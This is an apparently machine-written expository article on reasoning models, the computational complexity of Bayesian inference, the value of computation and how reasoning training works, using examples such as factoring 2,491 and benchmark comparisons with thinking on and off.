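# Reasoning models as evidence of demand for deeper computation per query

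## What changed in 2024 and 2025, and what is it said to show?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Until late 2024, nearly all of them answered straight away. Since then, the leading developers have moved to *reasoning models*, which are language models trained, mainly by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to write out a long stretch of working before they answer. Every word of that working takes computing, which costs money. The developers' willingness to pay for it looks like evidence about what people want from an AI. It looks like a particular problem for any design that responds to a hard question with an honest estimate such as "about 60% likely".

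### One pass and many passes

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. The text so far goes through a stack of layers, each doing arithmetic on the output of the layer below. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each pass produces one new token (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*). Engineers fix the number of layers when they design the network, so easy and hard questions get the same number of steps per pass.

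A *single-pass answer* is one that a model gives without first writing out intermediate reasoning. The name is a little loose, since a ten-token answer takes ten passes, but in each pass the only earlier output the model can draw on is the answer so far.

A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes for itself before answering. As Kahn (2026) describes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, the model writes a step to a scratch pad, the text on the pad goes back in through all the layers, and the cycle repeats until the final answer. This gives a network of fixed depth extra depth. A model with 22 layers that writes 1,000 tokens of working runs 22,000 layers one after another before its answer begins. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), the longest run of computation a standard transformer can do without writing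 anything readable is proportional to its number of layers.

Take a short question: is 2,491 a prime number?

A single-pass answer has to come out immediately, so it can rest only on quick checks. The number is odd, does not end in 5, and is not divisible by 3, since its digits add up to 16. Of the 266 numbers between 2,000 and 3,000 that pass these three checks, 127 are prime. A model limited to these checks would do best to answer "about 48% likely".

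With a chain of thought, the model can write out the divisions. Dividing by 7 leaves 6, by 11 leaves 5, by 13 leaves 8, and so on up through eleven primes that fail, until 47 goes in exactly: 47 × 53 = 2,491. The number is not prime. (A luckier chain of thought might start from the fact that 2,491 is 50² − 3², which gives the same two factors in one line. And a current model may well get a number this small right at once; harder questions have the same shape.)

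Some newer designs complicate this picture slightly because they run tokens through the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs a stack of 22 layers twice so that it acts as 44. Kahn reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had built this kind of looping into part of its GPT-6 Astra model, and that the loops' intermediate computations never reach the scratch pad. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Even with that limit, the length of the visible chain of thought no longer measures all the computation. The argument concerns *per-query computation*, which is all the computing used to answer one question, excluding training.

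### From o1 to a standard feature

Chains of thought predate reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, traces them to work from 2022 in which researchers got ordinary language models to write out intermediate steps with prompts as simple as "Let's think step by step". In 2024, developers began training models to produce these chains.

Much of that training is *verifiable-reward training*, which is reinforcement learning in which an answer is rewarded only if an automatic check finds it correct. For a maths problem, the check compares the final answer with the known one. For a programming task, it runs the code against tests. A model asked whether 2,491 is prime is rewarded for answering "not prime", but not for "prime" or "about 48% likely", because the check accepts only the correct answer and gives no credit for a probability.

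OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for the strongest American high-school students, the company's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. The full version of o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74%.

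That full version came out on 5 December 2024. In its system card, a safety document, OpenAI (2024) described the o1 family as a move from fast, intuitive thinking to also using slower, more deliberate reasoning. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1, rated it on a par with o1, and let anyone download, modify and sell it. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. They identified the release of o1 as the point when the field turned from single-pass generation to multi-step deliberation.

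In 2026, getting an answer from a leading model without reasoning takes some effort. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that "thinking", the vendors' word for reasoning, is always on in both models and that requests to disable it return an error. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists it as on by default for every model in the Gemini 3 series, though some have a "minimal" setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can still set reasoning effort to "none" on the lower-tier models GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

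### Two ways of not knowing

The 48% answer about 2,491 is an example of *hedging*, which means reporting an intermediate probability or declining to answer (*abstention*) instead of working further.

Hedges are usually judged by their *calibration*, meaning how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives things a 70% chance, they happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can sound cautious without being calibrated. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions the football pundit who makes timid predictions on purpose, to avoid losing credibility over a wrong one. If the pundit gives every favourite a 55% chance and the favourites win 80% of their matches, the pundit is hedging but is badly calibrated. The answer of 48% for each of those 266 numbers is much better calibrated, because 127 of them, or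 48%, are prime.

*Computational uncertainty* is uncertainty that more computing would remove without any new data. For example, the question of whether 2,491 is prime contained everything needed to settle it, and eleven failed divisions and one successful one were enough.

Now take a bent coin. Somebody tosses it ten times and gets seven heads. How likely is heads on the next toss? The right answer here is a *posterior*, the probability that a statement should have after one updates prior beliefs on all the data by Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis h and data D the rule is

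P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

A hypothesis gains weight to the extent that it made the observed data likely. If every possible bias of the coin seemed equally plausible before the tosses, applying this rule to each bias and averaging the chance of heads with the new weights gives (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or two thirds. Another year of computation on those ten tosses would give no reason to change this estimate. Only more tosses or a look at the coin would help. This is *data uncertainty*, which remains however long one computes because the evidence does not settle the question.

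The two hedges look alike to the recipient but differ a good deal. For the coin, two thirds *is* the posterior. The posterior probability that 2,491 is prime is zero, since arithmetic alone settles it, and 48% is just the best estimate available to a reasoner that has stopped early. Calibration does not distinguish the cases, because each number can match the frequencies perfectly. Many practical questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. Working through a program's code can largely settle whether it has a bug, but reveals much less about whether customers will like it.

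### The inference

All this bears on the *Scientist AI*, a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. In the 2025 version, an "inference machine" takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer. When the system lacks confidence, the probability is not close to 0 or 1. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later paper on the design, calls this part the *Predictor*.

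A system like that seems to sell the very thing that the market walked away from. Spelled out, the inference has five premises:

1. Developers could have served cheap single-pass answers that admit uncertainty.
2. They paid far more, for computation on each query.
3. What they bought was *instance-specific search*: trying, checking and discarding candidate solutions to the particular question asked.
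4. The search replaced hedging.
5. So a predictor that only hedges will face the same demand, and its users will press for it to search as well.

The last line is as much the conclusion as a premise, because it applies a finding about chatbots to a different kind of system. Each of the five can fail separately, and for different reasons.

Premise 1 says that developers passed over an alternative, so that alternative must have been available. OpenAI's "none" setting shows that a model could answer with little computation, but the answer also had to include a usable admission of doubt, such as the 48%. If single-pass models could only produce "prime" or "not prime" in the same confident tone, then developers never rejected hedging, because it wasn't an option.

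The second premise, which is about money, would fail if spending on the extra computing per question proved small compared with what developers spend anyway, or if it mostly replaced other spending, such as on training larger networks.

Length alone does not establish premise 3. The divisions of 2,491 are clearly search, since candidates are tried and discarded. But a model might spend as many tokens restating the question, or writing out a method it learned in training that works for every question of that type. Buyers would then have paid for more steps, and perhaps for better answers, without any search.

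Premise 4 depends on what models did before they could reason at length. If they mostly gave confident wrong answers, then reasoning replaced errors, and its popularity is weak evidence of how people feel about honest hedges. The o1 system card reports that on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and hallucinated on 61%, which leaves about 1% that it declined to answer. o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 44%, which leaves about 9%, so the reasoning model hedged more than its predecessor on this test. SimpleQA largely tests recall, however, and a model cannot work out a fact it never absorbed, so the result might be quite different in mathematics.

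Premise 5 can fail even if the other four hold. The people who bought reasoning models wanted finished answers, such as working code or a solved problem. One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a *guardrail*, which blocks an output or action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. The operator of a guardrail wants a probability to compare with a threshold. That operator might be content with two thirds for the coin but should be much less content with 48% for 2,491, so their satisfaction depends heavily on which sort of uncertainty the predictor's questions contain. The phrase "only hedges" also may not fit the design. Bengio and colleagues write that more computing power reliably makes their system's probabilities more accurate, and a predictor that can use more computing in that way need not stop at its first estimate.

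## When is it worth computing further instead of reporting a probability?

A reasoner has to choose between hedging and searching because posteriors can take a great deal of computation. For some questions, nobody knows a practical method that does much better than trying the possibilities one by one. If posteriors were easy to compute, the reasoner would find the right probability at once, and any remaining doubt would be data uncertainty. When computation is limited, the point at which the reasoner should stop depends on what somebody wants to do with the answer.

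### Why posteriors can be so expensive

Most of the theory concerns *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams with arrows running from variables to the variables they influence. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. *Inference* means computing the probability of one variable after observing some of the others.

In one simple-looking network, a machine sets 30 switches at random. A bell rings if the setting meets every condition on a long list, with entries such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 22 is on". The bell also rings when it has a fault, which happens once in a trillion runs. If the bell rings, how likely is it that there was a fault?

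Thirty switches have about a billion settings. If exactly one setting meets all the conditions, the machine hits it about once in a billion runs, roughly a thousand times as often as the bell has a fault. The probability that a fault caused the ringing is then about 0.1%, or lower if several settings work. If no setting works, only a fault can explain the ringing, so the probability is 100%. The correct probability is therefore never between 0.1% and 100%, but finding it requires knowing whether any setting meets all the conditions.

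That is the *satisfiability problem*, or SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, though it may be slow to find. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. "Fast" here means polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that Cooper proved exact inference NP-hard in 1990 with essentially this trick. A network can encode a SAT problem, so a fast method for inference in every network would also solve every SAT problem quickly.

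Rough answers are no easier to guarantee, as Dagum and Luby showed in 1993. An estimate of the fault probability guaranteed to be within 0.4 of the truth would distinguish 0.1% from 100%, and so solve the SAT problem. The textbook chapter *8 Reasoning with Uncertainty* states more generally that estimating a posterior within any absolute error below 0.5 is NP-hard. Always answering "50%" already keeps the error to at most 0.5, and no fast method can guarantee a lower limit on every network unless P = NP, where P is the class of problems that have fast methods. Dagum and Luby also ruled out fast randomised methods that succeed with high probability, given the standard belief that randomness does not make NP-hard problems easy.

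Counting solutions is even harder than finding one, and an exact probability requires a count, because the chance that a random setting meets the conditions is the number of solutions divided by the number of settings. Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting solutions stays intractable even for some restricted kinds of conditions where finding one takes only linear time. For most of these kinds, even an approximate count is intractable. In the 1996 version of this work, as Huggins describes it, Roth placed approximating posteriors within a fixed factor among the hardest counting problems, a class theorists believe is much harder than NP. A reasoner can therefore solve a puzzle easily without knowing even roughly what share of random attempts would solve it.

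All this assumes that P and NP differ, and AI systems have recently overturned similar assumptions. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, the conjecture that the time needed to solve SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a subexponential algorithm that also counts the solutions. But subexponential time can still be far more than polynomial, and P versus NP was still open on 24 November, when the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the chance that they differ at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The refutations have also had no practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input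 that could fit in a computer.

### Which posteriors are cheap

NP-hardness describes the worst case. Real networks often have structure that an algorithm can exploit, as the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference* points out, such as large groups of variables that have no bearing on each other once a few others are known. One useful measure is *treewidth*, which is low when a network is close to a tree and high when it is densely tangled. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, note that standard methods take time exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network, so a huge network can be easy. (They also argued that low treewidth is necessary for fast inference in general. Their proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it no longer works.)

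Approximation can also be fast when the probabilities in the tables are not too extreme. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) report that approximating a posterior is NP-hard for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0, but they found a fast randomised method for networks without such extremes. Huggins gives the exact condition. Each value of each variable has a ratio, which is its highest probability across all the settings of the variables that point to it, divided by its lowest. The largest of these ratios must not grow faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. If an infection raises the chance of fever from 5% to 60%, the ratio for fever is 12, which is not a problem. The bell rings with probability 1 on a good setting and 0 on a bad one with no fault, so its ratio is infinite.

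Huggins concludes that inference gets hard when variables come close to determining each other's values. In a network of loose, noisy influences, the posterior is often an intermediate number, and one can approximate it quickly. When the connections are rigid and logical, the posterior may well be 0 or 1, and finding it may take an enormous search. So the questions where a reasoner is tempted to stop early are often the ones where an intermediate probability is a poor substitute for the posterior. This is only a tendency, since the share of settings that solve a puzzle might be 37%, and that number can be just as hard to find as a yes or no.

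### What a transformer can do before and after it starts writing

There are even problems in P that a language model probably cannot solve if it answers at once. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from an earlier result that a transformer with no intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of and, or, not, and majority-vote gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, though the layers may get wider as the input gets longer.

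Many ordinary tasks seem to need depth. Examples include working out whether one can drive from A to B on a map of one-way streets, and tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long series of swaps. Each swap acts on the result of the previous one, so the work grows with the length of the series, while the model's number of layers is fixed.

These limits hold under two conditions. The first is that the network's internal numbers have at most about as many digits as it takes to write down a position in the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this as a realistic compromise. A network with a fixed number of digits falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, and cannot even take a majority vote over a long input, while one with unlimited digits is implausibly powerful. The second condition is that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes these tasks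 belong to. Nearly everyone believes this, but in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question.

A chain of thought changes the picture by an amount that depends on its length. For an input of n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal found the following:

| Length of the chain | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n steps | Little more; still not the street map, on standard conjectures |
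| About n steps | Track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| About n² steps | Solve the street map |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved, so the text serves as the memory that the layers lack. To work out which symbol the machine is reading, the transformer adds up all the past moves to get the current position, then finds what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

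Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and colleagues with an earlier, narrower result from 2023, that a chain of thought let transformers solve a particular modular arithmetic problem they probably could not solve without one. Li and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion under a stricter limit on numerical precision. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a chain of thought lets even a network with finite precision and a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems, which would otherwise need more layers as the problem grew.

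No single chain-of-thought budget is long enough for every problem. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that for any reasonable budget of at least n steps, raising it to a power slightly above 1 lets transformers solve strictly more problems. For instance, they can solve some problems in n^2.02 steps that they cannot solve in n² steps. The theorem does not depend on any unproven conjecture about complexity classes. The proof supposes that two neighbouring budgets solve the same problems, then pads the inputs with blank symbols to show that the next larger budget would add nothing either. Repeating this step eventually contradicts a classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time.

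The table shows that a transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P, but inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A chain of thought therefore lets a model compute more posteriors, but unless P = NP, no chain of practical length will be enough for some of them, and the model has to hedge or guess on those.

### What the worst case does not tell us

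These theorems concern inputs of every length, so they don't rule out a network that fails on long inputs but is flawless on short ones. For example, a large model could store which four-digit numbers are prime.

The positive results have a different weakness. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens, and a slightly unusual way of rescaling the network's internal values. They add that a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer would probably take too much compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting this kind of theory to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge. There is some evidence of a connection, though it is old by now. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 2023 finding by Dziri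 and colleagues that GPT-4 did worse on problems whose solutions required longer chains of dependent steps.

Above all, the theorems do not show how often people ask hard questions. If 95% of queries to a chatbot need only quick recall, it is little reassurance to the vendor that some of the other 5% are extremely hard. The value of the answer has to justify further computation on a particular query.

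### The value of computation

The economic version of this problem predates language models. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) credits Howard with the first mathematical measure of what information is worth to someone making a decision. In 1991, Russell and Wefald applied the same idea to computation under the name *rational metareasoning*. *Learning to select computations* (2017) distinguishes reasoning, which is deciding what to do, from metareasoning, which is deciding how to make that decision.

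The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of computing. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) carries the idea over to chatbots. For a single computation c, starting from beliefs b, it comes to

VOC(c, b) = E[ max U(a | b′) ] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

Here U(a | b) is the expected value of taking action a given beliefs b, each "max" picks the best action, and b′ is the reasoner's beliefs after the computation. The E averages over the computation's possible results. If no available computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop thinking and act.

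Suppose a chemist is deciding whether to make a compound. The chemist gains 100 if the compound is stable and loses 300 if it is not. At a 70% chance of stability, making it has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, so the chemist declines and gets 0. Now suppose a long calculation would settle whether the compound is stable. There is a 70% chance that it will show the compound is stable, in which case the chemist makes it and gains 100. Otherwise the chemist declines and gets 0. The calculation raises the expected value from 0 to 70, so it is worth running at any expense up to 70.

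At 99%, the chemist would make the compound without any calculation, for an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 300 = 96. Settling the question first with the same calculation would raise that to 99, so the calculation is now worth only 3.

| Chance of stability | Best choice without the search | Its expected value | Expected value with the search | Most the search is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
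| 30% | Decline | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 70% | Decline | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 75% | Either | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| 90% | Make it | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| 99% | Make it | 96 | 99 | 3 |

The value of the search peaks at a 75% chance that the compound is stable, where making it and declining are equally good, rather than at 50%, where the doubt is greatest. The position of the peak depends on the stakes. If an unstable compound blew up the laboratory at a cost of 30,000, the chemist would decline even at 99%, and the search would be worth 99 instead of 3.

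So far the 70% has reflected computational uncertainty, like the 48% for 2,491. If it reflects data uncertainty instead, the calculation is worth nothing. For example, stability might depend on an impurity that nobody has measured, so that 70% is already the posterior. Then b′ equals b however long the chemist computes, the best action stays the same, and only the cost remains in the formula. A laboratory test of a small sample could still be worth up to 70, because it would provide new data. AI agents can sometimes both compute further and gather data. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which deals with agents that operate software through its graphical interface, weighs reasoning against gathering evidence and checking outcomes in the same way, since all three take time, and adds that more computation is not an objective in itself.

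Real searches rarely settle a question completely. Say a shorter calculation would move the chemist from 70% either up to 90% (six times in ten) or down to 40%. At 90% making the compound is worth 60, and at 40% the chemist declines, so the calculation is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36. Another calculation might move the estimate to either 74% or 60%. Both are below 75%, so the chemist would decline either way, and the calculation by itself is worth nothing. A search that might fail altogether is worth proportionally less. If it has a one in ten chance of settling the question and otherwise leaves the chemist at 70%, it is worth 7.

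Computations are often useful only in combination. In the earlier example of 2,491, finding that 7 does not divide it raises the chance that it is prime from 48% to only 56%, and a reasoner who judged each division by its immediate effect might well stop there. All twelve divisions together determine whether it is prime. The full definition accounts for this by assuming that the reasoner goes on computing optimally after each step, but that makes the value intractable to compute in general, according to *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021). In practice people approximate it, for example by assuming that deliberation will end after the next step. That approximation undervalues long searches in which no single step is very useful by itself.

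### When the probability is the product

A predictor does not make compounds. It hands over a number, and somebody might reasonably ask why it should care about the chemist's threshold. One common way to judge such a number is the *logarithmic score*, which charges a forecaster −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The unit is the nat. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event pays 0.357 if it happens and 1.204 if it does not. When the 70% is calibrated, the average charge is

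0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.611 nats

A forecaster who settles the question first and then gives 100% to the truth has a log loss of 0, so the search reduces the average loss by 0.611 nats. If the forecaster were already at 99%, the search would reduce it by only 0.056 nats. For the bent coin, where the posterior is two thirds, the average loss is 0.637 nats, and another year of computing would not reduce it.

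The logarithmic score thus agrees with the chemist about data uncertainty, and about near-certainty unless the stakes are extreme. The two part ways in the middle. Under the score, the search is worth as much at 30% as at 70%, while for the chemist it is worth 30 in one case and 70 in the other. The calculation that moved the estimate to 74% or 60%, which had no value for the chemist's decision, still saves about 0.009 nats. A developer who trains a predictor on this score has a reason to reduce computational uncertainty wherever it occurs. A customer has a reason to pay only where the result might change what the customer does. (The distinction carries over to the Scientist AI, since Bengio and colleagues plan to build its inference machine with finite compute.)

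Demand for search should therefore be concentrated where the doubt is computational and a decision depends on it. Checking a proof that other work will rely on is one example. For forecasting, how much of the doubt more computing can remove is an empirical question. The rule does not predict that people will be willing to pay for long reasoning on every question. Leading models now reason by default on nearly everything, which makes sense only if they stop early when there is little to gain. There is reason to doubt that they do this well. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports that Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth when they divide a shared budget of tokens.

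## Is the extra computation really search on the particular question?

Premise 3 is that the extra computation developers paid for is search on the particular question. A long chain of thought is not enough to show this, and neither is the training, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

### How the training works

DeepSeek started from a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but has had no training in answering questions. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the company used reinforcement learning alone to turn it into a model called R1-Zero. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from DeepSeek's earlier *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Each training step has five parts:

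1. The model receives 32 questions whose answers a program can check.
2. It writes 16 answers to each question, working included. Some randomness in the choice of tokens makes the answers differ.
3. The program gives an answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is not. (There is also a reward for putting the working between the right tags, which the sums below ignore.)
4. Each reward r becomes an *advantage*, which measures how an answer did compared with the other answers to the same question: A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
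5. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Two limits in the formula stop the model from changing too much at once.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If none or all of them are correct, every score equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

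*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes a pointless detour in a correct answer more likely, along with the step that solved the problem. DeepSeek also put no constraints on how R1-Zero reasoned. If the model learned to search, it did so because answers that contained searching were correct more often.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its responses got longer throughout. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped. The model also suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering its work. In one example, it squared both sides of an equation and rearranged the result, then went back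 to the start to check each step.

### What models do with the extra tokens

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether the content of the extra text matters or just its length. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After identical reinforcement learning, two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, reached about 60% and 30% accuracy respectively.

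Even before this training, Qwen's answers showed four habits more often than Llama's: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. The researchers then trained Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples that reached wrong solutions worked just as well, provided they showed the habits. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens did not help, and Llama stayed at 30–35%. Late in its training, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts and wrote one candidate after another until one worked. This is a very clear case of search on the particular question, though Countdown is a game that practically requires search.

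*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, using GPT-4o to label 15,282 answers from 15 fairly small models on six benchmarks. The reasoning models considered alternatives in 22–52% of their answers, against 4–18% for comparable ordinary models, and corrected themselves in 21–55%, against 3–15%. So reasoning training is associated with much more search, but roughly half to three quarters of the reasoning models' answers showed no sign of considering an alternative.

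Self-correction seems to be more useful than considering alternatives. For each of 250 maths questions, Nyandwi and colleagues compared eight answers from the same reasoning model. Answers in which the model corrected itself were right 27 percentage points more often than answers in which it did not. For considering alternatives, the difference was only 5 points. They stress that these are correlations. They also counted how often a model reached the right answer after at least one detected failure in its reasoning. On the maths benchmark MATH-500, reasoning models recovered in 41% of such cases and ordinary models in 18%. On LogiQA2, a logic test where quick recognition is often enough, ordinary models recovered in 25% of cases and reasoning models in 11%.

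When early reasoning models searched, they were not very systematic. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examined solutions to a maths problem by o1, R1 and two other systems. One system seemed to attempt a whole solution and, if that failed, start a different approach, whereas a textbook search algorithm would return to the last good step and branch from there. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes models that missed essential candidates, invented invalid ones and repeated work. A model factoring 2,491 this way might divide by 7 three times and never try 47.

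*Wandering Solution Explorers* also argues that the success rate of such a search must fall exponentially as problems grow. For example, a solver that misses 5% of the branches it needs will find them all 60% of the time when it needs ten, but only 8% of the time when it needs fifty. The argument is sound if the miss rate stays fixed. But models have improved a great deal since the paper, so either they now miss a smaller share of branches or their first guesses are good enough that they need fewer.

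### The same model with thinking on and off

A comparison between a reasoning model and an older chatbot mixes up thinking with better data, larger networks and everything else that has changed. It is cleaner to take one model and switch the thinking off. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does this for a model called V4-Pro, which has two levels of thinking:

| Test | Thinking off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
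| HMMT, February 2026 (contest maths) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Apex Shortlist (harder contest maths) | 9.2% | 85.5% | 90.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 82.9% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| SWE Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

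Thinking brings very large gains in contest maths and small ones in academic knowledge. DeepSeek also tested a smaller model, V4-Flash, which helps to separate the effect of thinking from that of network size. On the HMMT, Flash without thinking scored 40.8%, better than Pro without thinking, so the bigger network did not make up for the lack of thinking. With High thinking, Flash scored 91.9%. Network size mattered more on the factual questions, where Pro without thinking (45.0%) beat Flash with maximum thinking (34.1%). Long thinking still raised Pro's factual score by about 13 points, perhaps because it helps the model recall facts that it has stored but does not produce at once.

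The modest gain in bug-fixing doesn't measure the full effect of search, because with thinking off, much of the search moved from the chain of thought into the model's actions. In that test, the model could take up to 500 steps in which it edited files and ran commands, so even without thinking it could try a fix, run the tests, see the fix fail and try another.

The comparison is imperfect. On the knowledge and reasoning tests, DeepSeek allowed 8,000 tokens with thinking off, against 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max, so some of the difference may come from answers that ran out of space. On the other hand, the maths prompts included an instruction to reason step by step even with thinking off, so those answers were not single-pass in the sense used so far, which would tend to narrow the difference.

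This leak is common. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) counted 113 "reflective" tokens in Qwen3-8B's answers to the MATH-500 problems with thinking off, and none in those of an older Qwen model without a thinking mode. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) reports that turning thinking off in a model trained on R1's outputs reduced its average output on the 2025 AIME from 15,214 tokens per problem to 6,614, and its accuracy from 33% to 20%. On grade-school maths, output fell much further, from 2,455 tokens to 261, and accuracy fell from 86% to 73%. Tests of this kind therefore probably understate how much models depend on written working.

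A well-known objection comes from *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025), which took a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs and filled its thinking space with a single sentence saying the thinking was finished. On two theorem-proving benchmarks, the model did about as well as before with less than a third of the tokens. On the other five benchmarks, it did worse with a single attempt but caught up when it had many. With a limit of 700 tokens on the 2023 AMC, a maths contest, it scored 51.3% without the thinking and 28.9% with it.

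The experiment doesn't show that the thinking is mostly padding, because the model still wrote out a worked solution after the dummy sentence. A limit of 700 tokens also cuts the thinking version off in mid-search, like making someone who is factoring 2,491 answer after trying divisors only up to 13. With around 3,500 tokens, thinking came out ahead on a single attempt. Ma and colleagues got their most impressive results by sampling many short solutions in parallel and picking one, for instance with a program that checks proofs. On tasks with such a checker, this beat long thinking with a seventh of the delay and a quarter of the tokens. Writing many candidates and discarding the failures is still search on the particular question, though the experiment does undermine the idea that the search has to be one long chain.

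On some tasks, extra thinking does not help. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on the individual characters of a text. Gemma4-31B scored essentially the same with thinking on and off on four tasks it had nearly mastered, and Qwen3.6-27B sometimes did worse with it on. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three models predicted how individual people had answered a survey. Thinking changed their accuracy by at most 2 percentage points and took 3 to 21 times as long. Both results are what we would expect from the value of computation, since there was almost nothing left to gain in the first case, and in the second a person's background does not determine their answers. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark that covers 72 domains in which thinking brings little or no benefit.

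### New abilities or better odds

"Search on the particular question" could also be the wrong description because the model did its searching during training. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over its 10,400 training steps. If training found which approaches tend to work and stored that in the weights, a later user's answer relies on the results of that search and involves little new searching.

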